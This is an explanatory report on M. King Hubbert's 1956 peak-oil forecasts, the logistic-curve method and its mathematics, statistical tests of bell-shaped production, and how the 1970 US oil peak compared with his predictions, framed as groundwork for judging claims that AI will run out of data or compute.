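# Hubbert's peak-oil forecasts and the claim that AI will run out of data or computing power

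## What Hubbert predicted in 1956 and the terms he used

Peak oil is the idea that oil production in a region, or in the whole world, rises to a maximum and then declines permanently because the amount of oil in the ground is limited. The American geologist M. King Hubbert (1903–1989) gave the idea its best-known form in March 1956, when he forecast that crude oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970 in the United States and around 2000 worldwide. American production peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades. New drilling methods then made it rise again after 2008, and it passed the 1970 level in 2018 (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*).

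Hubbert made the most famous exhaustion forecast, meaning a prediction that use of some input must stop growing around a given date because its supply runs short. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. Training language models takes very large amounts of text and computing power, and some observers expect a shortage of one or the other to cap what the models can do. Their reasoning looks a lot like Hubbert's, which can be checked against seventy years of results for oil.

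### The talk in San Antonio

Forecasting was a sideline for Hubbert. Ingebritsen and Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, describe him as a geophysicist who worked out how water and oil move through rock, and which way rock cracks when engineers pump fluid into it. Shell Oil hired him in 1943, and he became associate director of its research laboratory in Houston. The Academy elected him in 1955 for his geophysics, before he had made his first peak forecast. He had been thinking about resources for much longer, though. Deming, a harsh critic, traces the rising and falling curve back to 1934, when Hubbert drew one in a manual for Technocracy, a movement that wanted technical experts to run the economy in place of markets.

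Hubbert presented his forecast in 1956 at a regional meeting of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Inman writes in *The Oracle of Oil*, a biography of Hubbert, that about five hundred oilmen were in the hotel ballroom on 8 March. Just before the speech, a man from Shell's public relations office telephoned to ask whether Hubbert could take out the sensational parts, especially the prediction of a peak in ten or fifteen years. Hubbert replied that nothing about it was sensational, and the text Shell printed in June still has the dates.

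In his talk *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) also used the coming decline of oil to argue for nuclear power. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning three tons of coal or 13 barrels of oil, and he thought minable American rocks probably held several hundred times the energy of all the fossil fuels combined. This estimate assumed that breeder reactors, which make fuel from the common and otherwise useless form of uranium, would become standard fairly soon. He expected the country to still have liquid fuel, because industry could make it from coal, tar sands, or oil shale, a rock that gives off oil when heated. He estimated that American oil shale could yield 1,000 billion barrels of oil, several times his figure for crude.

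Hubbert's oil forecast covered only crude oil that flows from ordinary reservoirs to ordinary wells, later called conventional oil. He mostly assumed that oil technology would stay at its 1956 level, whereas for uranium he allowed for future techniques to enlarge the supply and counted rocks that nobody was yet mining for it.

### Five quantities of oil

In oil statistics, "reserves" can mean several different quantities, and a fair number of arguments about peak oil result from confusing them. Hubbert's figures for the United States show how much these quantities differ.

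| Term | Meaning | United States crude oil, start of 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in place | All the oil underground in a region, whether or not anyone can extract it | No direct estimate; the other figures imply very roughly 450 billion barrels before production began |
| Ultimate recovery | All the oil a region will ever yield, past and future together | 150 billion barrels, or 200 billion in a high case |
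| Cumulative production | All the oil extracted up to a given date | 52.5 billion barrels |
| Proved reserves | Oil already found that producers can extract at present prices with present methods | 30.0 billion barrels |
| Production peak | The year of highest output, which is not the year the oil runs out | About 1965, or about 1970 in the high case |

The figure of 450 billion barrels is three times 150 billion, because Hubbert said that the techniques of the time recovered only about a third of the oil underground. He called ultimate recovery the "ultimate potential reserve", which is easy to confuse with "proved reserves" but means something much bigger. Subtracting cumulative production and proved reserves from the 150 billion barrels leaves 67.5 billion, or 45 percent of the total, that the industry had yet to find or prove. Hubbert's forecast therefore included undiscovered oil, rather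 than just dividing known reserves by yearly output. That division gives about twelve years (30.0 billion barrels at the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion a year), but it would not have helped predict the peak, since he fully expected large discoveries.

The 150 billion came mostly from other geologists' estimates. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had studied each of the world's sedimentary basins and put American land at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised that to 130 billion, because production over the previous two decades suggested that Weeks's figure was somewhat low, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. He then checked the total against an estimate by another oil geologist, Wallace Pratt, of 170 billion barrels for all petroleum liquids. Without the liquids that come from natural gas, Pratt's figure is about 144 billion. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, credits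 the estimate to Weeks and Pratt and says Hubbert did not make it himself, which seems a little too strong, since he had raised Weeks's figure by more than a third. The same article calls the extra 50 billion barrels in the high case arbitrary. That seems right, since Hubbert did not derive the amount from anything and only compared it to eight fields the size of East Texas, then the standard example of a giant field.

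### Counting rectangles

Hubbert first showed that growth could not last. American crude production had risen by 7.9 percent a year between 1880 and 1930, which doubles output every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold, so the 100 million barrels the country produced in 1903 would become 100 billion barrels a year, and no finite resource can support such growth for long. Growth at such rates also makes a long production history misleading, because much of the oil was extracted recently. Producers took eighty years, from 1859 to 1939, to extract the first half of all the oil the country had yielded by the end of 1955, and only sixteen years to extract the second half.

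To get from "growth must stop" to a date, he did the following:

1. Plot yearly production, *P*, against time. Production is zero before the first well and zero again once the oil has gone, so the two ends of the curve need no forecasting.
2. Use the fact that production is the rate at which cumulative production, *Q*, grows: *P* = d*Q*/d*t*. The area under the curve up to any date is then cumulative production to that date, and the area under the whole curve, ∫*P* d*t* from beginning to end, is ultimate recovery.
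3. Take a value for ultimate recovery from the geological estimates.
4. Rule the graph into rectangles of known area. On the American chart each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels, so 150 billion barrels allowed six. Past production had filled slightly more than two, which left about four.
5. Draw the rest of the curve by hand so that it carries on from present production, fills the remaining rectangles and comes down to zero.

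Hubbert thought the last step left little choice in how to draw the curve. Production was still rising, so the peak had to lie in the future and above the current rate. But old fields drain slowly, so a long decline had to take up a good part of the four rectangles. If production kept rising for more than a few years, too little area would be left for that decline. He concluded that if the total was 150 billion barrels, production had to peak in about 1965.

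Adding two more rectangles, or 50 billion barrels, moved the peak only to about 1970, at a height of 3 billion barrels a year according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. A third more oil delays the peak by only five years because both curves start from the same point in 1956 and are already rising, so they cannot diverge much within a decade. Nearly all of the additional oil is produced later, through a broader peak and a slower decline. The peak date is therefore fairly insensitive to errors in the total, at least errors of that size.

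Hubbert's 1956 paper gives no equation for its forecast curves. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, notes that Hubbert gave no functional form in that paper and had specified the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for a running total, by 1959. Deming also says that Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand. The derivative of a logistic curve is a bell that is symmetric about its peak, but Richard Duncan points out in *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, a letter to the editor of Oil & Gas Journal, that Hubbert's American curve is not symmetric. People often describe the 1956 forecast as the product of an equation. Ingebritsen and Manga, for instance, identify the curve as the derivative of the logistic curve, which fits Hubbert's later work.

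Hubbert wrote that production passes through "one or several maxima" before it declines to zero, and his two worked examples differ. Ohio had three maxima close together in the 1890s and then a long, slow decline. Illinois had two peaks decades apart, because prospectors first drilled where surface rocks gave them clues and eventually ran out of such places. After 1937 they made a second, larger round of discoveries with the seismograph. Deming complains that Hubbert, in expecting one hump for the whole country, assumed without justification that it would behave like Ohio.

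The complaint is a strong one, but it overlooks how Hubbert treated Illinois. He took an estimate of about 4 billion barrels for the state's ultimate recovery, counted the squares on his graph, found that more than half were still empty, and concluded that Illinois was due a third cycle of discovery. So his method could predict a second or third rise if the estimated total already included the oil behind it. It could not show oil that the estimate had left out, so his forecasts depended almost entirely on that estimate.

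### The forecasts

Hubbert applied the same procedure to coal and natural gas, to Texas and to the world.

| Resource | Ultimate recovery | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|
| United States crude oil | 150 billion barrels | About 1965 |
| United States crude oil, high case | 200 billion barrels | About 1970 |
| Texas crude oil | 60 billion barrels | About 1965 |
| United States natural gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | About 1970 |
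| Texas natural gas | 340 trillion cubic feet | About 1970 |
| World crude oil | 1,250 billion barrels | About 2000 |
| United States coal | 950 billion short tons | About 2150 |
| World coal | About 2,500 billion metric tons | About 2150 |

These forecasts do not all deserve the same confidence, because some depend on a peak height that Hubbert acknowledged he had to assume. For American oil, he argued that the area left under the curve practically determined the date. For world oil, he assumed a peak of two and a half times the production rate at the time and said that a different height would change the date. A higher peak would come sooner because it would use up the oil faster. For coal, he assumed a peak of three times the output at the time for the world and four times for the United States. He added that if world coal production stayed where it was, the supply would last about 1,250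 years.

The total for world oil was also much less certain. Weeks had estimated roughly 1,000 billion barrels for the world, including 155 billion in the Middle East. Within a few years, discoveries there had made his regional figure look far too small, and Hubbert replaced it with 375 billion, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude figure. The estimate for the most important region had more than doubled in under a decade, which made the world total an uncertain basis for predicting a date 44 years ahead.

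### The argument in general form

Without the geology, Hubbert's reasoning comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total supply is fixed, and it is possible to estimate it now.
2. Use follows a single rise and fall, and the total sets its size.
3. Use keeps growing until the limit makes itself felt.

Therefore use will peak at a date that one can work out in advance.

Hubbert supported the first premise by arguing that fossil fuels took 500 million years to form and that no significant amount will be added in the next few thousand. This is hard to dispute, but it concerns oil in place, and he needed a figure for ultimate recovery. He acknowledged that the only certain thing about ultimate recovery is that it cannot exceed the oil originally there, which by his own figures was about three times the total he used. Because methods of getting more oil out of old fields work slowly,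 he thought that improvements over the next 10 or 15 years would make the decline less steep without much changing the date of the peak. This seems reasonable for a forecast that ends in 1970, but much less so for one that ends in 2000.

The second premise is stricter than anything Hubbert claimed about resources in general, as Illinois shows, but the forecast depends on it, because if production can rise a second time, the predicted peak may not be the last.

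The third, continued growth, is easy to overlook because growth was so obvious in 1956, but the forecast depends heavily on it. In the American drawing, continued growth pushes the curve up until too little area is left under it for production to keep rising. The coal figures show that without growth, the same stock lasts for centuries at a level rate, and no date for a peak follows. Production can also fall because buyers have found something better, which is roughly what Hubbert hoped nuclear power would bring about. Even if a peak of that kind came in the forecast year, it would not be evidence that oil had run short.

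This report tests three premises: that production rises and falls once, that the total is fixed, and that growth continues up to the limit. For oil, it tests the first with the logistic curve and the American peak of 1970, the second with the gap between fixed and recoverable amounts, and the third with the world forecasts. For AI, it tests the second with the stock of training text and the third with computing power. The record of oil forecasts bears on whether all three premises carry over to AI together.

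## The logistic curve and what past production can reveal

The estimates of ultimate recovery available to Hubbert ranged from 110 to 590 billion barrels for the United States, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Hubbert peak theory*. The spread bothered him, and from 1962 he tried to calculate the total from the industry's records of production, reserves and discoveries. To do that, he needed an equation in place of the hand-drawn curve.

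The equation Hubbert used assumes that production rises and falls once and, more strictly, that the fall mirrors the rise. If production follows this pattern, the early part of the curve contains information about the rest, including total production.

### From an equation to a bell

Let *Q* be cumulative production, *K* ultimate recovery and *r* the growth rate at the very beginning. The logistic model is

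d*Q*/d*t* = *rQ*(1 − *Q*/*K*)

The left side is yearly production, *P*. On the right, *rQ* by itself would give exponential growth. The bracket is the fraction of the total that producers have yet to extract. It starts close to 1, so early growth is nearly exponential, and it falls to zero as *Q* approaches *K*. The rest follows by algebra:

1. Integrating the equation gives *Q*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *a* exp(−*rt*)). The constant *a* is (*K* − *Q*₀)/*Q*₀, the ratio of oil remaining to oil already extracted at whatever date the clock starts.
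2. Plotted against *Q*, production is a parabola. It is zero at *Q* = 0 and at *Q* = *K*, and highest halfway between, so the peak comes at *Q* = *K*/2.
3. Putting *K*/2 back into the equation gives the height of the peak, *rK*/4.
4. *Q* reaches *K*/2 when *a* exp(−*rt*) = 1, so the peak comes at *t* = ln(*a*)/*r*.

The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic equation to describe populations whose growth slows as they fill their environment, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* recounts. The analogy to oil is loose because a population can shrink, while cumulative production cannot.

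Hubbert had weak reasons for choosing the logistic curve. Brandt (2009), in *Methods of forecasting future oil supply*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, found no justification for the choice in the 1959 paper that introduced the curve. Hubbert published a full derivation in 1980, but it assumes that production plotted against cumulative production forms a parabola, which is more or less what it was meant to show. A parabola is a simple curve that meets the requirement of zero production at both ends, but countless lopsided curves meet it too.

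Abrams, in *A Physical Basis For Hubbert's Decline From The Midpoint Empirical Model*, treats a reservoir as a sealed container of oil and pressurised gas with a pipe in it, to offer insight into why Hubbert succeeded. The model is deliberately simplified and covers only one reservoir, whereas the production curves of real fields tend to be lopsided. Fiévet, Forró and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK*, describe production from a typical North Sea field as climbing quickly, reaching a peak or plateau and then declining in any of several ways.

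The oil forecaster Jean Laherrère argued instead from the central limit theorem, which makes the sum of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. The United States without Alaska and Hawaii, he said, had over 20,000 producers acting at random. Brandt replied in the 2006 paper that the theorem requires the quantities to be independent. Producers watch the same prices, use the same pipelines and obey the same regulators, so they tend to expand and cut back together. This objection seems to me to defeat the argument, although production could still be bell-shaped for some other reason.

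Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, states in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) that no physical or chemical law requires cumulative production to follow a logistic curve. The case for the curve therefore rests on how well it fits past production.

### Reading the total off a straight line

Dividing both sides of the logistic equation by *Q* gives

*P*/*Q* = *r* − (*r*/*K*)*Q*

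This is the equation of a straight line. An analyst takes each year's output as a fraction of all the oil extracted so far and plots that fraction against cumulative output. If production is logistic, the points fall on a downward-sloping line that meets the vertical axis at *r* and the horizontal axis at *K*, so the analyst can estimate the total from production statistics alone, without any geology. Claerbout and Muir (2008), in *Hubbert math*, show that the straight line, the S-curve, the bell and the original equation are mathematically equivalent, so accepting the line means accepting the symmetrical bell too. They also warn that the rise in production is a poor guide to the decline, because in practice nothing forces the two rates to match.

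Hubbert made his 1962 fit on semilogarithmic paper, using American data from 1911 to 1961 and his own judgement of what fitted best. He arrived at *K* = 170 billion barrels, *a* = 46.8 and *r* = 0.0687, with time counted from the middle of 1910. The formulas then give:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production by mid-1910 | 170 / (1 + 46.8) | 3.6 billion barrels |
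| Time from mid-1910 to the peak | ln(46.8) / 0.0687 | 56 years, so mid-1966 |
| Output at the peak | 0.0687 × 170 / 4 | 2.9 billion barrels a year |
| Cumulative production at the peak | 170 / 2 | 85 billion barrels |

A University of Michigan calculus problem, *Math 115 Exam 2 Problem 2 (peak oil) Solution* (2008), has the same three constants and the same date. Cavallo puts the peak in 1967, or in 1973 if the total was 225 billion barrels, a figure Hubbert considered possible.

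Cavallo's article gives the growth rate as 0.687, which is ten times too high. With that value, the peak would fall in early 1916 at 29 billion barrels a year, roughly what the whole world produced in 2004. This is only a misprint, since the article's other results match a rate of 0.0687.

The fit also agrees well with a figure from Hubbert's earlier talk. In 1955 American output was 2.42 billion barrels and the running total reached 52.5 billion, a ratio of 4.6 percent. The 1962 line gives 4.7 percent at that point.

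### How weakly the data fix the total

Logistic curves with very different totals can fit the same production history almost equally well. Cavallo rebuilt Hubbert's data series and refitted the curve with the total, *K*, set at various values from 150 to 600 billion barrels. He measured each fit by r-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and it ranged from 0.9946 to 0.9991. With a total of 350 billion barrels, about twice Hubbert's, the curve still fit the data closely and peaked in 1982. Cavallo concluded that it is impossible to determine from past production how much oil is in the ground.

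The unexplained variation does rise sixfold, from 0.09 to 0.54 percent, so the data lean towards a small total. But running totals are smooth, and many rising curves fit them closely. An error in one year's total also carries over into the next, so 51 yearly totals provide much less information than 51 independent observations.

The best fit was also a poor guide. It put total production at 150 billion barrels, with a peak in 1964, and Cavallo notes that there was good reason to reject it even in 1962. American wells were producing 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million if regulators and pipelines had allowed it, so a lack of oil was unlikely to cause a peak within two years. By 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion barrels, according to Deming, though that includes oil from Alaska and oil that could not have been recovered with 1962 methods.

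The total, *K*, is hard to estimate early because it enters the equation only through the bracket, 1 − *Q*/*K*. When producers have extracted 2 percent of the oil, the bracket is 0.98, and doubling *K* raises it to 0.99. At 10 percent, doubling *K* raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. Wars, recessions and price changes can easily hide differences this small.

Such events can also make a limit look closer than it is. In the logistic equation, only the shrinking amount left to produce can slow growth, so a fit treats every slowdown as evidence of a nearby limit. Hubbert's 1956 graph shows American oil production leaving its exponential path around 1930. According to Cavallo, demand fell by 22 percent between 1929 and 1932, and federal and state governments then rationed production to match demand. Weak demand therefore caused at least part of the early slowdown.

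Counts of oil fields show when the method works. Fiévet and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the number of fields discovered in Norway, with separate curves for fields above and below 50 million barrels. Explorers had already found most of the large fields, so that curve had levelled off and its ceiling was clear. They were still finding small ones, and a wide range of ceilings fitted that curve equally well. Fiévet and colleagues conclude that data cannot determine the ceiling until growth has visibly slowed towards it. To estimate the ceiling for small fields, they also had to use the order in which explorers had found fields of different sizes.

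Forecasters can reasonably reply that growth slows well before the peak. In *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, Sterman and Richardson (1983) built a computer simulation of the world's oil and applied rival estimating methods to the data it generated. Hubbert's method could give an accurate total as early as twenty years before the peak, while a method based on geological analogy overestimated the total. The algebra makes this plausible, because at Hubbert's growth rate producers have extracted a fifth of the total by then, and *P*/*Q* has fallen a fifth below its starting value. But in a simulation the modellers know that there is a fixed total to find, and the difficulty of the test depends on the disturbances they include.

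Discoveries give earlier warning than production, because companies must find oil before they can pump it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* dates the peak of American discovery to the late 1930s, about three decades before the peak of production. Cavallo adds that discoveries of large fields fell from about five a year in the late 1940s to about one a year in the 1950s. This decline was probably better evidence of a coming peak than anything in the production curve. Hubbert, however, trusted the production fit more, and considered the total he estimated from discoveries of large and small fields valid only to an order of magnitude.

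### Why doubling the total delays the peak so little

In the logistic model, an error in the total, *K*, moves the peak date only a little. When *K* is much larger than *Q*₀, the oil extracted by the starting date, *a* is nearly *K*/*Q*₀, so the peak date, ln(*a*)/*r*, depends on *K* only through its logarithm. Doubling *K* therefore delays the peak by ln 2/*r*. At Hubbert's growth rate, that is 0.693/0.0687, or about ten years. Cumulative production also doubles about every ten years while growth is exponential, so reaching the new halfway mark takes only one more doubling.

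The best point in favour of exhaustion forecasts is the counterintuitive effect of growth on how long a resource lasts. An extra 150 billion barrels would last 62 years at the 1955 rate of production, but less if production kept growing. Forecasters noticed this effect long before Hubbert. Brandt's review cites David Day's 1909 calculations, which gave American oil 90 years at the 1909 rate of use but only 25 if use kept growing.

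The figure of ten years does assume that *r* stays the same when *K* changes. A forecaster who already has decades of data cannot assume that, because both numbers must fit the same record. If the total is larger, less of the observed slowdown comes from depletion, and the underlying growth rate must have been lower. The effect shows up when Hubbert's figures for yearly output and cumulative production in 1955 go into the logistic equation with different totals:

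| Assumed ultimate recovery | Implied *r* | Peak year | Peak output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion barrels | 7.1% | 1964 | 2.7 billion barrels a year |
| 200 billion barrels | 6.3% | 1972 | 3.1 billion barrels a year |
| 300 billion barrels | 5.6% | 1983 | 4.2 billion barrels a year |
| 600 billion barrels | 5.1% | 2002 | 7.6 billion barrels a year |

The peaks in the top two rows are close to the ones Hubbert drew by hand, 1965 and 1970. Raising the total from 150 to 300 billion barrels now delays the peak by nineteen years instead of ten. Cavallo's refit gives a similar delay of about fifteen years when the total rises from 170 to 350 billion.

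Nineteen years is still short next to 62, so a weaker form of the forecasters' point still holds. Brandt concluded much the same in the 2009 review, writing that simple models probably cannot predict the year of a peak precisely but are likely to be useful for predicting the decade, for a given estimate of the total. That estimate matters a good deal, because Cavallo's range of totals, all of which fitted the data closely, corresponds to peaks anywhere from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

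The argument also weakens as growth slows. At 2 percent a year, doubling the total adds about 35 years, which leaves far more time for prices, techniques and habits to change.

### Brandt's test on 139 regions

Whatever total it uses, the logistic forecast assumes that production follows a bell-shaped curve. In a 2006 paper, Brandt tested this assumption on 139 production histories, from single American states to continents and the world, with data from as early as 1859 to 2004. Brandt compared six shapes. Three were symmetrical: a bell, a triangle made of two straight lines, and a sharp-pointed curve that grows and then declines exponentially. The other three were the same shapes with different slopes on either side of the peak. For the bell, Brandt used a Gaussian curve, which closely resembles the logistic one but has thinner tails.

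A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so Brandt compared the curves using a score that penalises extra parameters. If no curve had at least a 99 percent probability against the next best, Brandt judged from the plots or left the region undetermined.

| Shape | Best fit among symmetrical shapes (123 regions) | Best fit among all six (74 regions) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical bell | 59 | 5 |
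| Symmetrical triangle | 26 | 6 |
| Symmetrical exponential | 26 | 7 |
| Lopsided bell | not included | 14 |
| Lopsided triangle | not included | 10 |
| Lopsided exponential | not included | 25 |
| Undetermined | 12 | 7 |

Among symmetrical curves, the bell curve fit best in a little under half the regions, more than any other shape. When the comparison included asymmetrical curves, it fit best in only 5 of 74 regions. The second comparison excludes 49 regions that had too little history after a peak to measure a decline.

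Production grew faster than it declined in 67 of the 74 regions, with median rates of 7.8 percent a year for growth and 2.6 percent for decline. This is reassuring for anyone who fears a sudden collapse in supply, but it undermines the rule that the peak comes at *K*/2. If a region's output grew and then shrank exponentially at those median rates, it would peak after yielding only a quarter of its oil. An analyst who doubled cumulative production at the peak to estimate the total would get half the true figure.

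Brandt found that a region's size had almost no effect on how well the bell curve fit its production, measuring the error of each fit relative to the region's average output. Cumulative production accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in fit, and land area for just over 1 percent. Some of Hubbert's followers had expected the curve to fit large regions better, since the irregularities of the smaller areas within them should cancel out.

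Oil production in the United States was unusually symmetrical. Its growth and decline rates differed by 2.4 percentage points, compared with a median difference of 5.2. Brandt thinks that Hubbert's forecast would almost certainly have been worse for another country, and that a triangle would have worked about as well as a bell curve for the United States.

Brandt's test measured only how well curves describe past production, and Brandt did not claim to have tested forecasts. A forecaster who has not yet seen a decline may have no better option than to assume that it will mirror the rise. The 139 histories also overlap, because they include both states and the regions containing them, and both countries and their continents, so the test counts some oil several times.

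However, the comparison favored all six curves because Brandt first removed 16 regions whose production had several widely separated peaks or was too chaotic for any of them to fit. Those regions supplied only about 3 percent of world output in 2004. Another six, including Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the former Soviet Union, stayed in as borderline cases, and the two groups together supplied 36 percent. A single rise and fall was therefore a doubtful description of over a third of the world's oil production, even in hindsight. Brandt also cautioned that some of the declines in the sample would probably turn out to be temporary, and the American decline ended two years after the paper appeared.

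### Illinois and Ohio

The regions Brandt removed included Illinois and Ohio, the two examples in Hubbert's 1956 talk. Illinois is the stronger evidence against curve-fitting, because the method would have failed there even under the best possible conditions. By 1936, production had clearly risen, peaked and then declined for some 25 years, so an analyst would not have had to guess when growth would slow. A logistic fit would have given a definite total, but one that was far too small. The seismograph made possible a second peak in 1940, which Deming estimated was about four times as high as the first.

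Geologists had good reason to expect more oil in Illinois. Hubbert explained that glacial deposits covered nearly the whole state and hid the rocks that prospectors relied on, and that geologists already knew the entire basin might contain oil. They knew this from studying rocks, and could not have learned it from production figures. In 1956 Hubbert used this kind of geological evidence to predict a third cycle for the state. He later left it out when he tried to estimate the total from production and discovery records alone.

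According to *Hubbert peak theory*, Hubbert answered the objection about technique by arguing that past production already reflected past technical advances, so extending the trend allowed for future advances at the same rate. This is sensible for gradual improvements, such as slightly better drill bits every year, but it does not work for the seismograph, which did not affect the Illinois figures until companies started using it.

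Ohio, with its long, slow decline, looked like the safer example. By the time of Brandt's study, Ohio's production had peaked several times, decades apart. Deming reports that the state produced more than 27 million barrels in 2019, beating the record it set in the 1890s.

Analysts can describe histories like these by adding several bell curves, one for each round of discovery or new technique. Brandt warns in a review that the close fit this produces is often spurious, because modellers have no independent reason to expect a cycle of a particular size or at a particular time. Someone forecasting Illinois production in 1936 could have added a second curve, but would have had to guess its height and date.

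## What counts as a correct forecast: the United States peak of 1970

For the United States as a whole, no second rise in oil production contradicted Hubbert's forecast until 38 years after the 1970 peak. Deming reports that the National Academy of Sciences, in a tribute after Hubbert's death, called his theory a "mathematical proof". But the forecast included several claims that can be right or wrong separately: the year of the peak, its height, the total amount of oil the country would produce, the speed of the decline and the cause.

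| Claim | Hubbert's own estimate, 1956 | His high case, 1956 | His revision, 1962 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year | About 1965 | About 1970 | Mid-1967 | 1970 |
| Peak output, billion barrels a year | 2.7 | About 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 without Alaska; 3.5 for the whole country |
| Ultimate recovery, billion barrels | 150 | 200 | 170 | 239 already produced by 2021, with Alaska |
| Decline | About as fast as the earlier growth | Somewhat slower | Mirror image of the growth | 3.1 percent a year to 1979 without Alaska; 1.7 percent a year to 2008 for the whole country |

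### The date, the height and the total

Hubbert's well-known date of 1970 came from his high case. His own figure in 1956, 150 billion barrels, put the peak in 1965, but production grew until 1970. He reached the later date by asking what would follow "if we suppose" that his figure was 50 billion too low. This was only a generous supposition, but later accounts give the 200 billion a firmer status. Hubbert's review of his record, presented at a symposium in 1980 and printed in the National Bureau of Standards' *Oil and Gas Supply Modeling* (1982), describes 150 to 200 billion as the range on which the industry had agreed. It gives the two peak dates as 1966 and 1971, each a year later than in the original. A conference abstract, *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* (2014), gives about 200 billion as his estimate, while Deming treats it as his absolute upper limit.

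The 1962 revision has a better claim to success. Hubbert explained in 1980 that he had fitted the logistic curve to cumulative discoveries and then delayed it by 10.5 years, because production had trailed discoveries by about that much since 1925. This puts the peak in mid-1967, a year later than the constants in Cavallo's version put it. Hubbert thought the uncertainty was no more than about three years, so the actual peak in 1970 just falls within it.

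It was also a real prediction, because nothing in the production figures suggested a peak. In 1970 output was almost exactly on the straight line it had followed since 1932, and anyone extending that line would have expected more growth. Even in 1972, Hubbert considered it an open question whether the previous year's small drop was the start of the decline.

Both forecasts of peak output were too low. The lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) produced 3.24 billion barrels in 1970, which is the fairer figure for comparison because Hubbert's total left out Alaska. His own estimate was 17 percent below it, and the high case was about 7 percent below. Part of the error came from dating the peak too early, since output that grows for five more years reaches a higher peak.

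Hubbert's estimate of total production was the weakest part of his forecast. By 1980, after ten years of decline, he had lowered it from 170 billion barrels to between 162 and 165 billion because new discoveries were falling short of his curve. According to Cavallo in Oil & Gas Journal, the lower 48 states had produced about 170 billion barrels by 2002 and were adding 1.76 billion a year, so the additional data had moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The shale boom does not explain the error, because it had not yet started. Later fits did only somewhat better. *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, which used data through 1995, put the national total at 222 billion barrels, which the country has since passed.

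Hubbert's 1962 equation forecast the decline well for 1979 but poorly for 2008. It gives 2.5 billion barrels for 1979, when the lower 48 states produced 2.45 billion. It gives about 0.6 billion for 2008, the low point of the decline, when the whole country produced 1.8 billion. The high case of his 1956 forecast was more accurate. AAPG Explorer found that output between 1985 and 2000 was only slightly above that curve, largely because of oil from Alaska and the deep Gulf of Mexico.

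### Natural gas

Hubbert's gas forecast used the same method, so it is a useful second test. In 1956 he expected production to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. According to his own review, production had already reached 20.7 trillion in 1969, nearly 50 percent more. According to Cavallo's article, gas peaked shortly after oil, so the date was roughly right. Hubbert later raised his estimate of the total gas the country would ever produce from 850 to 1,000 and then 1,050 trillion cubic feet, and moved the peak to 1975 or 1976. But by 2005 the country was producing about twice as much gas as his model allowed.

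The gas peak also had an obvious cause other than depletion, so a forecaster could easily have got the date right and the reason wrong. The Federal Power Commission set the price of gas sold across state lines, and in the 1960s it kept gas at less than a third of the price of oil for the same energy. Companies therefore had little reason to look for more gas. Most gas also came out of the ground along with oil, so its production tended to peak when oil production did. After the government let prices rise almost sixfold between 1973 and 1983, gas production kept falling for a while and then stabilised.

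### Regulators and imports

The oil peak raises the same problem. State regulators caused most of the idle capacity of the early 1960s, especially the Texas Railroad Commission, which despite its name controlled oil production in the largest producing state.

This control, called prorationing, began after the huge East Texas field was discovered and the Depression started, when the price of a barrel fell from $1.15 to ten cents. Each state forecast demand for the coming month and told operators what percentage of a standard rate they could produce. World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* explains that the standard rate depended on a well's depth, a rough measure of the operator's costs. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (2009) describes the arrangement as a government-sponsored cartel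 that shifted production from cheap wells to expensive ones. The production figures for most of the period Hubbert studied therefore partly reflect what regulators allowed.

Cheap imports could have caused American oil production to peak much sooner. Middle Eastern oil reached East Coast ports at 60 to 70 percent below the American price. In 1958 American demand rose by 300,000 barrels a day, yet domestic production fell by 460,000 while imports grew by 42 percent. Domestic producers won their fight with importers in March 1959, when the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory import quotas. Refiners received import tickets, and inland refiners who could not use theirs sold them to coastal refiners for roughly the difference between the domestic and imported prices. Cavallo argues in Oil & Gas Journal that without the quotas, production would have peaked in 1957 because domestic oil could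 not compete with imports. If he is right, the quotas delayed the peak by thirteen years, and Hubbert's method could not have anticipated them.

### Depletion

However, regulation and imports do not explain why production failed to recover. In the early 1960s, the United States produced 7.1 million barrels a day and had another 3.6 million idle, for a total capacity of 10.7 million. If production had grown as fast as American demand, which rose about 3.9 percent a year in the 1960s, it would have reached 10.7 million in about 1972. Instead it peaked at about 9.4 million. The earlier capacity figure was probably too high, since it left out limits on pipelines and storage, but some capacity must have been lost because old wells were running down and companies were not finding enough large fields to replace them.

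The 1970s were a harder test. Oil prices quadrupled after the Arab embargo of 1973, which should have led companies to produce any oil they had been holding back, but production in the lower 48 states kept falling. From 1973 to 1979 proved reserves shrank by about 1.5 billion barrels a year, so roughly half of each year's output was not replaced by new reserves. The test was imperfect because Congress controlled the price of some domestic oil and exploration cost at least 25 percent more in the United States than abroad. Still, such a long decline at such high prices is hard to explain unless the easily accessible oil was running short.

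Depletion therefore seems to explain why production peaked around that time and kept falling, while quotas, imports and demand strongly influenced the exact year. Cavallo takes a similar view and suggests treating the total in Hubbert's equation as the most accessible oil under given prices, techniques and politics, rather than all the oil the country would ever produce. On that reading, the forecast could be right about the peak even if it was wrong about the total.

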